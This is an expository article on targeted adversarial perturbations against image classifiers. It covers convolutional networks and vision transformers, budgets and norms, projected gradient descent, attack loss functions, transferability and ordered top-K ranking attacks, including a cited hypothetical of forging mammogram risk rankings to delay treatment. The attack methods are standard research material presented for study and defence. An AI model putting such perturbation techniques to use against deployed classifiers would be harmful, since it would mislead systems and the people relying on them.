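# Targeted adversarial perturbations and the vulnerability that image classifiers of different architectures share

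## Image classifiers, small perturbations and what it means to share a vulnerability

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". A targeted adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, computed to make the classifier output a class the attacker has chosen. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Attackers can compute such perturbations for convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, and for vision transformers, which process images differently. Some perturbations made for one network also work on another. Saying that these networks share a vulnerability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

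### From pixels to a prediction

The input to a classifier is an array of numbers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network passes this array through a series of layers. Most layers multiply their input by learned weights and apply a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, produces 1,000 logits. A function called the softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. The softmax preserves their order, so the prediction is the class with the highest logit.

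An attacker cares about the margin of one class over another, which is the first class's logit minus the second's. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 7.1 for "cat", 5.3 for "dog" and −2.0 for "ostrich". The margin of "cat" over "dog" is 1.8, and an attacker who only wants an error has to close that gap. An attacker who wants "ostrich" has to close a gap of 9.1 and also raise "ostrich" above "dog" and the other 997 classes.

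The tool for closing such gaps is the input gradient, which describes how one output changes with each pixel value. For a chosen logit it is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the logit rises or falls as that one value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives with respect to the weights during training, also delivers the derivatives with respect to the pixels. Stacking the gradients of several outputs gives a matrix, the Jacobian; for all 1,000 ImageNet logits it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. If x is the image, δ a small change to it and z the logit of some class, then

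z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + (input gradient of z at x) · δ

where the dot stands for multiplying each pixel's change by its rate and adding up the products. For a deep network the formula holds only near x. For a linear score, a plain weighted sum of the pixels, it is exact everywhere, and the input gradient is just the list of weights.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network processes an image with small filters, which are grids of weights, often three pixels by three. The network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the products, moves the filter along and repeats, so the same weights apply at every position. The output is a map of where some pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these maps. In between, the network shrinks the maps by pooling, which replaces each small block of values with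 its maximum or average, or by moving the filter in larger steps. A value deep in the network therefore depends on a large part of the image, but only through many local operations. *Open Horizons* (2025), a comparison of pretrained networks, describes ResNet-50, a common convolutional baseline, as an initial convolution followed by four stages of "residual" blocks that each add their input to their output, and a final average over all positions that leaves 2,048 numbers. One linear layer can turn these into logits. ConvNeXt, a later convolutional design, uses larger filters and other details taken from transformers.

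*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020), introduced the vision transformer (ViT). It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so that a 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, maps the list to a vector through a learned linear projection, and adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds an extra vector, the classification token, to the sequence. The sequence then passes through the transformer layers, 12 of them in the Base size, ViT-B. Each layer has an attention step, which updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents, and a step that processes each vector separately. Attention can thus connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer. The network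 computes the logits from the final state of the classification token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer of a convolutional network has locality and the two-dimensional neighbourhood of pixels built in, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data.

Despite these differences, each design is a chain of differentiable operations from pixels to logits. Each therefore has an input gradient, which is almost all that a gradient-based attack requires.

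Both designs also serve as backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into features. A smaller, task-specific "head" then turns those features into a class, a set of bounding boxes or another output the application needs. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) explains that people reuse backbones because an application then needs far less labelled data of its own and training costs less. A backbone can also stay frozen while only the head is trained.

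Convolutional networks and vision transformers both remain in use, largely because their ranking depends on the data and task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After pretraining on 303 million images, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet pretrained on the same data. Three years later, after more than 1,500 training runs, Goldblum and colleagues still found convolutional networks ahead on most tasks, although a vision transformer was among their three best backbones overall. Narrower comparisons have mixed results. In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), a ConvNeXt backbone was better at detecting changes between satellite images than vision transformers, even ones pretrained on satellite imagery. In *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR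 Event Classification* (2026), a study of signals from fibre-optic sensors, every vision transformer beat every ResNet once the system had 128 labelled examples per class.

Two further results on backbones complicate comparisons of vulnerability across architectures. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, trained 64 backbones from scratch on images of trees and kept everything else in the system fixed. Convolutional and hybrid designs performed best, and three of the four plain transformers failed outright, labelling almost every pixel "tree". But the spread within a family was about as wide as the spread between families, so comparing one ResNet with one ViT reveals little about convolution and attention in general. Networks with different architectures can also be trained from the same model. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a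 vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, then distilled it by training smaller networks to reproduce its features. They released both ViT and ConvNeXt versions. The ConvNeXt versions keep their convolutional stages, as *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) notes, yet they learned from a transformer. If a perturbation made for one of these distilled networks also worked on another, their shared teacher would be an obvious possible cause.

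### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

A perturbation is the array of changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values. To rule out the trivial attack of pasting in a photograph of an ostrich, researchers fix a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed. They measure its size with a norm, usually one of the following:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.
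- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A perturbation that uses all of this budget on all 150,528 values has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of about 12 and an ℓ1 norm of about 4,700. A budget is therefore meaningful only when its norm is given, and a network that withstands a budget in one norm may fail in another. All these norms are only rough measures of how visible a perturbation is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance but can produce a large perturbation in all of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, conceded that no such distance perfectly measures similarity to the human eye, but they used the customary ones, as most researchers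 have.

A linear score is the easiest case for seeing why a small perturbation can change a logit by a large amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked it out for the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n values and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The rise therefore grows with the number of values, even though the limit on each value stays at ε. At ε = 8/255 and 150,528 values, weights that average 0.001 in size give a rise of 4.7. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its contributions are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel.

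An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class that the attacker chose in advance. With 1,000 classes, 999 outputs would meet the untargeted goal and only one would meet the targeted goal. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack towards every class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack meets its goal. The same perturbed images can have a high untargeted rate and a targeted rate near zero, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the goal is stated.

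Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its input gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts black-box attacks by the information they use. Some query the network and use its scores, others use only its predicted labels, and a third kind never queries it. In the third kind, the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and then tries it on the victim model.

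### The ostriches of 2013

People were fooling classifiers years before anyone tried it on deep networks. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could get past linear spam filters by inserting harmless words, and by 2013 Battista Biggio and others had used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers such as support vector machines. Deep networks had by then become the dominant method for image recognition, after a convolutional network called AlexNet outperformed every earlier method on ImageNet in 2012.

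Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the present field in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the targeted problem in the form it still has, which is to find, for an image x and a wrong class l, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the classifier output l while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they ran a standard optimiser on an approximate version, and it reliably found perturbations. Their best-known illustration shows ordinary photographs that AlexNet classified correctly beside copies that look the same, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches.

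Szegedy and colleagues then tried their perturbed images on networks other than the one they had attacked. The attacked network misclassified all of the images made for it. Networks with different layers, or trained on a different part of the data, misclassified some of them too, though in most pairings far fewer. Each perturbation was aimed at a particular class, but the trials counted any misclassification, so they measured untargeted transfer. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues called this generalisation across architectures the most intriguing fact about the phenomenon. The architectures were still fairly similar, since the vision transformer did not appear for another six years.

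### Three claims about a shared vulnerability

Researchers observed from the start that each network misclassified images perturbed to fool it, and that some of those perturbations also fooled other networks. They wanted to explain both observations together. It helps to give each observation a name.

- Common susceptibility: each of several networks can be steered by a perturbation computed for that network.
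- Transfer: a perturbation computed on one network also succeeds on another.
- Common cause: a single property of the networks, their training or their data accounts both for the susceptibility of each and for the transfer between them.

Common susceptibility says that for every network there is a perturbation. Transfer needs one perturbation that does for several networks, a stronger demand. Two tiny classifiers with four pixels show the gap. Each computes the margin of "ostrich" over "bus", and outputs "ostrich" when that margin is positive:

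A = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.3

B = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 0.3

The weights of A are (1, 1, 1, 1) and those of B are (1, −1, 1, −1). On a uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, both margins equal −0.3 and both classifiers output "bus". Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises A's margin by 0.4, to +0.1, so A outputs "ostrich". B's margin doesn't change, because the four changes cancel. An attacker can steer B to "ostrich" by raising the first and third pixels by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1, which raises B's margin by 0.4 and leaves A's unchanged. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can therefore steer either classifier to the same target on the same image, but neither of these perturbations works on the other classifier.

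No third perturbation within the budget steers both classifiers. Raising only the first and third pixels by 0.1 lifts each margin by 0.2, which is too little, and no allowed perturbation lifts both margins by more. (The two margin changes always add up to twice the combined change in those two pixels, so at most to 0.4.) With a budget of 0.2, raising the same two pixels by 0.2 lifts both margins by 0.4, and both classifiers output "ostrich". But the attacker used both sets of weights to find this perturbation. One computed on A alone, with the larger budget, would raise all four pixels by 0.2 and leave B's margin at −0.3. So the existence of a perturbation that steers two networks is a weaker property than transfer, in which the perturbation is computed without the victim network.

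A and B have no overlap at all in the four-pixel example, and in high dimensions chance alone produces almost none. If each weight in two linear scores on 150,528 values is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, the best perturbation for the first score raises it by 150,528 × ε. The same perturbation typically moves the second by about 388 × ε, a quarter of one per cent as much, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Both scores are highly susceptible, yet perturbations barely transfer between them. Trained networks are neither linear nor random, but the calculation gives a baseline. Two networks can both be susceptible without responding to pixels in similar ways, whereas a perturbation that transfers between them requires some similarity in how they respond, and what that similarity is needs explaining.

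The four-pixel example is also relevant to the claim of a common cause, because A and B are vulnerable for the same reason, yet perturbations don't transfer between them. Each adds up many small contributions, and an attacker can make them all push the score in the same direction. Conversely, every perturbation transfers perfectly between a network and an exact copy of it, but the copying doesn't explain why an attacker can steer either one.

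Different experiments test the three claims. To test for common susceptibility, the researcher runs a separate white-box attack on each network, with the same images, target classes, norm and budget, and reports the targeted success rate for each. Random noise of the same size is a good control. High rates on every network establish common susceptibility for those networks at that budget. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the attack may have been poor. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe how several defences presented at one conference in 2018 relied on "gradient masking", which hides useful gradients from the attacker but leaves the weakness in place. Other attacks soon got round these defences.

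To test transfer, the researcher must compute the perturbations using only the surrogate, apply them unchanged, and count how often the victim outputs the chosen class. The victim's errors on the unperturbed images, and on images with random noise, show how many mistakes it would have made anyway. Ideally, the researcher also repeats the test with the roles swapped, since perturbations may transfer more easily in one direction between a ResNet and a ViT than in the other. In one result from Wang and colleagues, a simple iterative attack computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 had an untargeted success rate of 99.6% on ResNet-50 itself and 7.5% on a vision transformer, which shows how much the first two claims can differ.

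Measurements of either kind cannot establish a common cause without an intervention that changes the suspected cause, holds the rest fixed, and tests whether susceptibility and transfer both change. One suspect is the non-robust feature, a pattern in the training images that predicts the label but whose link to the label a small perturbation can reverse. If networks of both families rely on the same non-robust features, then training them on images without those features should make each harder to steer and reduce transfer between them. If only one of these drops, the features explain only that one. Pretrained networks from public collections are poorly suited to this test because they often share training data and sometimes, as with the DINOv3 family, a teacher. Networks trained from scratch under one fixed recipe, like those of Lin and colleagues, are better suited, although that study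 compared accuracy and ran no attacks.

An intervention can make a classifier less vulnerable without showing what caused the vulnerability. Adversarial training, for example, trains a network on perturbed images so that it classifies them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits, the error rate on images perturbed with their one-step untargeted attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But adversarial training changes both the features a network uses and the shape of its response to pixels, so the drop has more than one possible explanation.

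## How a perturbation steers a network toward a chosen class

### Two ways to pose the problem

Suppose an attacker has a network's weights, an image x and a target class t. One way to pose the targeted problem, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, is to look for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖, such that the classifier outputs t on x + δ and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

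The result is a distance: how far the image has to move before the network classifies it as t. The other way is to fix a budget ε in advance and push the network towards t as far as the budget allows. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) writes this as

minimise L(x + δ, t), such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the loss L is a number that falls as the network comes to favour t. The result for each image is then success or failure at that ε. An attack can succeed within a budget only if the smallest successful perturbation fits inside it, so repeating the second attack at several budgets gives an upper estimate of the distance.

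The first form is awkward to solve because a prediction jumps from one class to another, so the requirement "outputs t" has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the requirement with a penalty and minimised

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs t. If the constant c is too small, keeping the perturbation short takes priority and the prediction never changes. If c is too large, the first steps rush towards t and the attack ends with a larger perturbation than it needed. On handwritten digits, values of c below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave less economical perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that succeeded, trying 20 values and running the optimiser for 10,000 steps at each. The budget form needs no such search.

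### One iteration of projected gradient descent

The usual method for the budget form is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used first-order attack, meaning an attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker starts with δ at zero, or at random values within the budget, and then repeats six operations:

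1. The network processes x + δ and produces its logits (the forward pass).
2. The attacker computes the loss from the logits and the target class.
3. Backpropagation delivers the input gradient of the loss, one number for each pixel value.
4. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α, down where its gradient entry is positive and up where it is negative.
5. Where the total change to a value now exceeds ε, the attacker cuts it back to ε (the projection onto the budget).
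6. Where a value has left the valid range, the attacker resets it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

In symbols, one iteration is

δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t)) )

where ∇L is the input gradient and Π performs the last two operations. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise treats the budget and the valid range as one set of limits. With a budget of 8/255, for example, a pixel value of 0.98 could move anywhere between 0.949 and 1.011, but the valid range ends at 1, so the attack keeps it between 0.949 and 1.

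*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for the untargeted goal. The loss measures how badly the network does on the true class. The attacker increases this loss, so the targeted attack's minus sign becomes a plus, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

The fourth operation, the signed-gradient step, moves a pixel value with a tiny gradient entry as far as one with a large entry. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each value separately, so moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. That is why moving every value by its full allowance was optimal for the linear score of Goodfellow and colleagues. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, so the attacker moves along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

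Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Splitting the same budget into smaller steps is much more effective. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the single step had an untargeted success rate of 49.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 99.6% for ten steps of one tenth the size. The input gradient describes how the network responds only near the current image, and an iterative attack recomputes it after each step. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations resembled the gradient at the clean image less as the budget grew, and that some pointed partly against it. For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues kept the step at 1.6/255 and the budget at 16/255 but ran 300 iterations instead of ten. A pixel value can move from its original level to the limit of the budget in ten steps, so most of the later iterations change which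 values are at the upper limit and which are at the lower.

Because PGD follows local gradients, it could get stuck at a poor perturbation when a much better one exists within the size limit. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Each image therefore had many different perturbations that worked about equally well, and they conjectured that other first-order attacks would not find much better ones. Their experiments used small images and the untargeted loss, so the conjecture is only a reasonable assumption for targeted attacks on ImageNet.

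### One step in numbers

The simplest loss for a targeted attack is the margin of the true class over the target class t, which the attacker tries to bring below zero. In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a school bus scores 1.5 higher for "bus" than for the target "ostrich", and the gradient of this margin has an ℓ1 norm of 200.

In a signed step every entry contributes its full size, so to first order

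change in lead = α × (ℓ1 norm of the gradient) = 0.0075 × 200 = 1.5

A step of 0.0075, about 1.9/255, therefore closes the gap, and anything slightly larger puts "ostrich" ahead of "bus".

If the example also includes a third class, "crane" (the bird), the logits might start at 8.0 for "bus", 6.5 for "ostrich" and 6.3 for "crane". The step raises "ostrich" by 0.9 and lowers "bus" by 0.6, which leaves both at 7.4. Some of the pixel changes that raise the "ostrich" logit also raise the "crane" logit, which goes up by 1.3 to 7.6, so the network now outputs "crane". This would count as a success for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack has failed, even though the step raised "ostrich" and lowered "bus" as its loss required.

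On ImageNet a targeted attack has 999 margins to win. Each has its own gradient, and a pixel change that helps with one may hurt another. Even for a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues note, no single perturbation can usually align with the weights of all the classes at once. The attacker has to find a compromise among them. (An attack that fixes a whole ranking of classes has still more margins to satisfy.)

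The arithmetic is also only a first-order estimate, and the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its perturbed copy, on two small-image datasets, and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. But many networks are made up of small regions of image space, each with its own exactly linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the original and perturbed images lay in different regions, and that a line in the signed-gradient direction crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. These results are compatible because a curve made of many short straight pieces can still follow a roughly linear trend. A first-order estimate can therefore get the direction of a change right but the amount wrong, which is another reason for an attacker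 to take several steps.

### Three objectives

Attackers mostly use losses that take the other classes into account, or that ignore all of them, including the true class. Write z for a logit and p for the probability that the softmax computes from the logits. The three most common objectives are:

- Cross-entropy towards t: L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j)
- The Carlini-Wagner margin: L = max(z of the strongest other class − zₜ, −κ)
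- The plain logit: L = −zₜ

Cross-entropy is also the usual loss for training classifiers. Lowering it raises the target's probability and reduces the total probability of the other classes. The Carlini-Wagner margin compares t with whichever other class currently has the highest logit, and stops improving once t leads by κ, which the attacker chooses. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a shifted version of this loss that reaches zero only when the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. In the bus example, "crane" would therefore keep the shifted loss above zero. The plain logit loss does not compare t with any other class.

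Each objective steers the attack by pushing logits up or down. The table gives the push on each logit, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, so a positive number pushes the logit up. The values are for the three classes of the example, as if the network had no others, with κ = 0.

| Objective | Before the step (bus 8.0, ostrich 6.5, crane 6.3) | After the step (bus 7.4, ostrich 7.4, crane 7.6) | Much later (bus 5, ostrich 14, crane 7) |
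|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ostrich +0.84, bus −0.71, crane −0.13 | ostrich +0.69, bus −0.31, crane −0.38 | ostrich +0.001, bus −0.0001, crane −0.0009 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | ostrich +1, bus −1, crane 0 | ostrich +1, bus 0, crane −1 | all 0 |
| Plain logit | ostrich +1, others 0 | ostrich +1, others 0 | ostrich +1, others 0 |

Cross-entropy pushes down each rival class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. The margin loss pushes down only the highest-scoring rival, at full strength. When "crane" overtakes "bus", the loss switches to "crane", which may let "bus" rise again, so the attack can alternate between them for several iterations. Maximizing the "ostrich" logit alone ignores the rivals, and it will also raise "crane" if the network uses similar patterns to recognize both classes.

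In the last column, the cross-entropy push has almost disappeared. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, trace this to the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit:

cross-entropy: −1 + pₜ

plain logit: −1

At the start pₜ is small and the two derivatives are nearly equal. As pₜ approaches 1, the cross-entropy derivative approaches zero, while the plain logit's stays at −1. Cross-entropy's derivatives for the other classes' logits shrink too, because each equals that class's probability and these probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ. *S⁴ST* (2024) extends this derivation back through the network and shows that the input gradient shrinks as well. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images under attack on ResNet-50 and found that with cross-entropy the gap between the target's logit and those of other classes soon stopped growing.

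In exact arithmetic, a fading gradient would not shorten the steps of an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, because multiplying a gradient by 0.001 doesn't change the sign of any entry. But in 32-bit arithmetic, once the other classes' probabilities total less than a few parts in 100 million, pₜ rounds to exactly 1 and the loss's gradient with respect to the target's logit becomes exactly zero. The objectives also differ in direction, since cross-entropy, after the common factor 1 − pₜ drops out, raises the target's logit minus a weighted average of its rivals' logits, whereas the plain logit objective raises the target's logit alone. The fading hardly matters to a white-box attacker who only wants the network to output t, since it sets in after the attack has succeeded, but it does matter to one who wants the target's logit to lead by a large margin, usually in the hope that the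 perturbation will transfer.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 handwritten digits, using the smallest-perturbation form of the problem. Cross-entropy did better than their description of it as the worst of the seven suggests. With randomly chosen targets and their preferred way of keeping pixels valid, it succeeded every time, though its perturbations were about 25% longer in ℓ2 norm than those from the margin of the logits. The serious failures came from objectives built directly on probabilities. The margin computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44% of the images. The target's probability changes with its logit at a rate of pₜ(1 − pₜ). This rate is close to zero at a clean image, where pₜ is near 0, so such an attack may never make progress. It is also close to zero at the end of a successful attack, where pₜ is near 1. The logarithm in cross-entropy removes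 the first of these flat stretches but not the second.

With any of these objectives, a perturbation can improve the loss and still fail. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" if it raises the loss on the true class without changing the top class. The targeted equivalent is a perturbation that lifts the target class "ostrich" from 800th place to second, which may greatly lower the loss without changing the prediction.

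### The gradient's path through a convolutional network

The backward pass starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. It then works from the last layer to the first, using the gradient with respect to each layer's output to calculate the gradient with respect to that layer's input. The calculation depends on the type of layer.

In ResNet-50, the gradient of the loss with respect to the 2,048 final features is a sum of the classes' weight vectors, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit. If the loss is a margin between two logits, the gradient is the difference between those two classes' weight vectors. Each feature is an average over a 7 × 7 map, so each of the 49 positions receives an equal share of the gradient.

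The gradient then passes back through the convolutions. Each input value receives the sum of the gradients from every filter position that covered it, each multiplied by the weight applied to the value there. With a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, a value away from the border receives gradients from nine positions in each output map. The gradient therefore spreads out on its way back to the image, and a single position in the last map can affect the gradient at pixels across a large part of the image.

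Two common operations block part of the gradient. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so it passes the gradient where its input was positive and stops it everywhere else. In max-pooling, only the largest value in each block receives any gradient. In a residual block, one copy of the gradient goes back through the convolutions and another bypasses them. Wei and colleagues credit this bypass with keeping gradients stable in deep networks. Attackers sometimes alter these rules to improve transfer to other models, though a white-box attack works without such changes. One attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark draws more of the gradient from the bypass, and another lets the gradient pass through ReLUs that would have stopped it.

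### The gradient's path through a vision transformer

In a ViT with a classification token, the whole gradient starts at that token's final state. It reaches the image only through attention, because attention is the only operation in which the patches' vectors affect the token.

In an attention step, the token receives a weighted sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₉₇v₁₉₇

with one term for each of the 196 patches and one for the token itself. Each vⱼ, called a value, is a learned linear function of vector j. Each weight aⱼ comes from a softmax over scores, which measure how well a "query" computed from the token matches a "key" computed from vector j. The gradient follows both factors. Through the values, patch j receives a share proportional to aⱼ, so a patch that the token hardly attends to receives little this way. Through the weights, the gradient shows how the loss would change if attention shifted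 towards or away from patch j. This second route fades when a weight is close to 0 or 1, for the same reason that probabilities gave Carlini and Wagner poor objectives.

The gradient through the attention values may be most of what an attack needs. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that omits the gradient through the attention weights and randomly drops some patches of the perturbation. When the perturbations were computed on a ViT, the attack still had an untargeted success rate of 95.3% on that ViT.

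Both parts of every transformer layer have residual connections around them, so a copy of each vector's gradient bypasses each part, as in a ResNet. The part that processes vectors separately sends each vector's gradient back only to that vector, while attention mixes gradients across vectors again in each earlier layer. The gradient then reaches the patch embedding, the linear projection at the network's input. The backward pass multiplies the gradient for each patch vector by the transposed projection matrix, which gives 768 numbers, one for each value in that patch. The learned position vectors don't affect this step because they don't depend on the image. Since the patches don't overlap, each pixel value receives its gradient through exactly one patch vector, whereas in a convolutional network it usually receives it through several overlapping filter positions.

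The resulting gradient has one number for each pixel value, in an array of the same shape as ResNet-50's. PGD takes the sign of each number regardless of how the network computed it, so the same code can attack either network if the attacker swaps the model and prepares the image as the new model expects. Carlini and Wagner wrote in a 2016 footnote that architecture had no bearing on their attacks. They were referring to ResNet and Inception, which are both convolutional networks, but the remark also holds for vision transformers.

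The procedure usually succeeds on undefended networks, though success isn't guaranteed. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, several targeted attacks reached a 100% success rate on ResNet-50 when the attacker had its weights, and several untargeted attacks reached 100% on ViT. These results can't be used to compare the two networks because the attacks had different goals.

There is less evidence on how the gradients differ. In *TESSER*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) cite earlier studies to argue that gradients in a transformer's deeper attention layers are unstable and specific to that network. Their attack sets those gradients to zero and slightly blurs the perturbed image at each step, which reduced the high-frequency energy of the perturbations by 12%. Wei and colleagues suggest that global attention may make a ViT's gradients more variable, while its residual connections and normalisation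 steady them, but they present this as a reason for including a ViT in their experiments rather than as a measured result. Both accounts are plausible, but neither establishes that a transformer's gradients are noisier than a convolutional network's.

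## How a perturbation can fix a whole ranking of classes

An ordinary targeted attack controls only the class at the top of the network's ranking. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, set a harder goal. In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker picks K wrong classes t₁, t₂, …, t_K and puts them in order. The attack succeeds only if these are the network's K highest-ranked classes, in exactly that order. In terms of the logits, the perturbed image must satisfy

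z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(t_K) > z(j) for every class j not on the list

with every pixel value still between 0 and 1 and the perturbation as small as possible. With K = 1 this is the targeted attack of the previous section.

Each class on the list must have a higher logit than every class below it, which for K = 30 on ImageNet gives 29,535 inequalities. It is enough to satisfy the K − 1 inequalities between neighbours on the list and the 1,000 − K between the last target and the unlisted classes, because the rest follow from these. That makes 999 inequalities for any K, but a longer list is harder because a change that helps satisfy one inequality can make another harder to satisfy. With K = 1, raising the target's logit helps with all 999, whereas with K = 30, raising the tenth target's logit helps it beat the eleventh but reduces the ninth's lead over it.

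An attacker will not meet this goal by luck, because there are about 6 × 10⁸⁹ ordered lists of 30 wrong classes. Chance errors therefore don't inflate the success rate here, as they can for untargeted attacks.

### Why anyone would want to fix a ranking

Zhang and Wu first showed that existing targeted attacks can leave the true class near the top of the ranking. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50 with nine values of the constant c and 1,000 iterations for each. The network ranked the target class first for every image, but the true class had an average rank of 2.6. It stayed among the top five for 87.0% of the images, so a system that used the five highest-ranked classes would usually still have the right answer.

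An attacker who only wants to remove the true class from the top k can use a simpler attack. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, approximated the network's k nearest decision boundaries as flat surfaces and moved the image towards all of them at once. Their attack is untargeted, because any other classes may fill the top k.

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example of why the order of classes could matter. A program sorts mammograms into seven levels of risk, and an attacker wants to delay a patient's treatment. A forged ranking of "moderate, low, minimal" looks coherent, whereas "low, very high, minimal" might arouse suspicion. The paper's experiments use ImageNet photographs and random lists of classes. One list begins "mask, analog clock, slide rule, Siberian husky" and would look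 odd to anyone who read it.

Two years later, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, added that security evaluations now recommend testing beyond the top class, citing a guideline from the US standards institute NIST. That guideline concerns differential privacy, a way of adding noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person, so it is weak support for testing image classifiers against forged rankings. The better reason for studying these attacks here is that they are a demanding test of shared vulnerability, and researchers have run them on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

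### Losses that encode an order

Zhang and Wu proposed two losses. The first extends the Carlini-Wagner margin by adding up K terms:

L = sum over i = 1, …, K of max(0, highest logit outside {t₁, …, tᵢ} − lowest logit within {t₁, …, tᵢ})

The i-th term is zero once the first i targets beat everything else, so the whole sum is zero only when the ranking is right (apart from ties). On the way there, though, the loss can undo its own progress. Paniagua and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with five classes and the target ranking 2, 3, 1. If the network currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1, the three targets are already in the right relative order and the main obstacle is class 4. In this state the loss equals

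(z₄ − z₂) + (z₄ − z₃) + (z₄ − z₁)

which pushes all three targets up with equal force. The next iteration may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, with class 4 out of the way and the order of the targets reversed.

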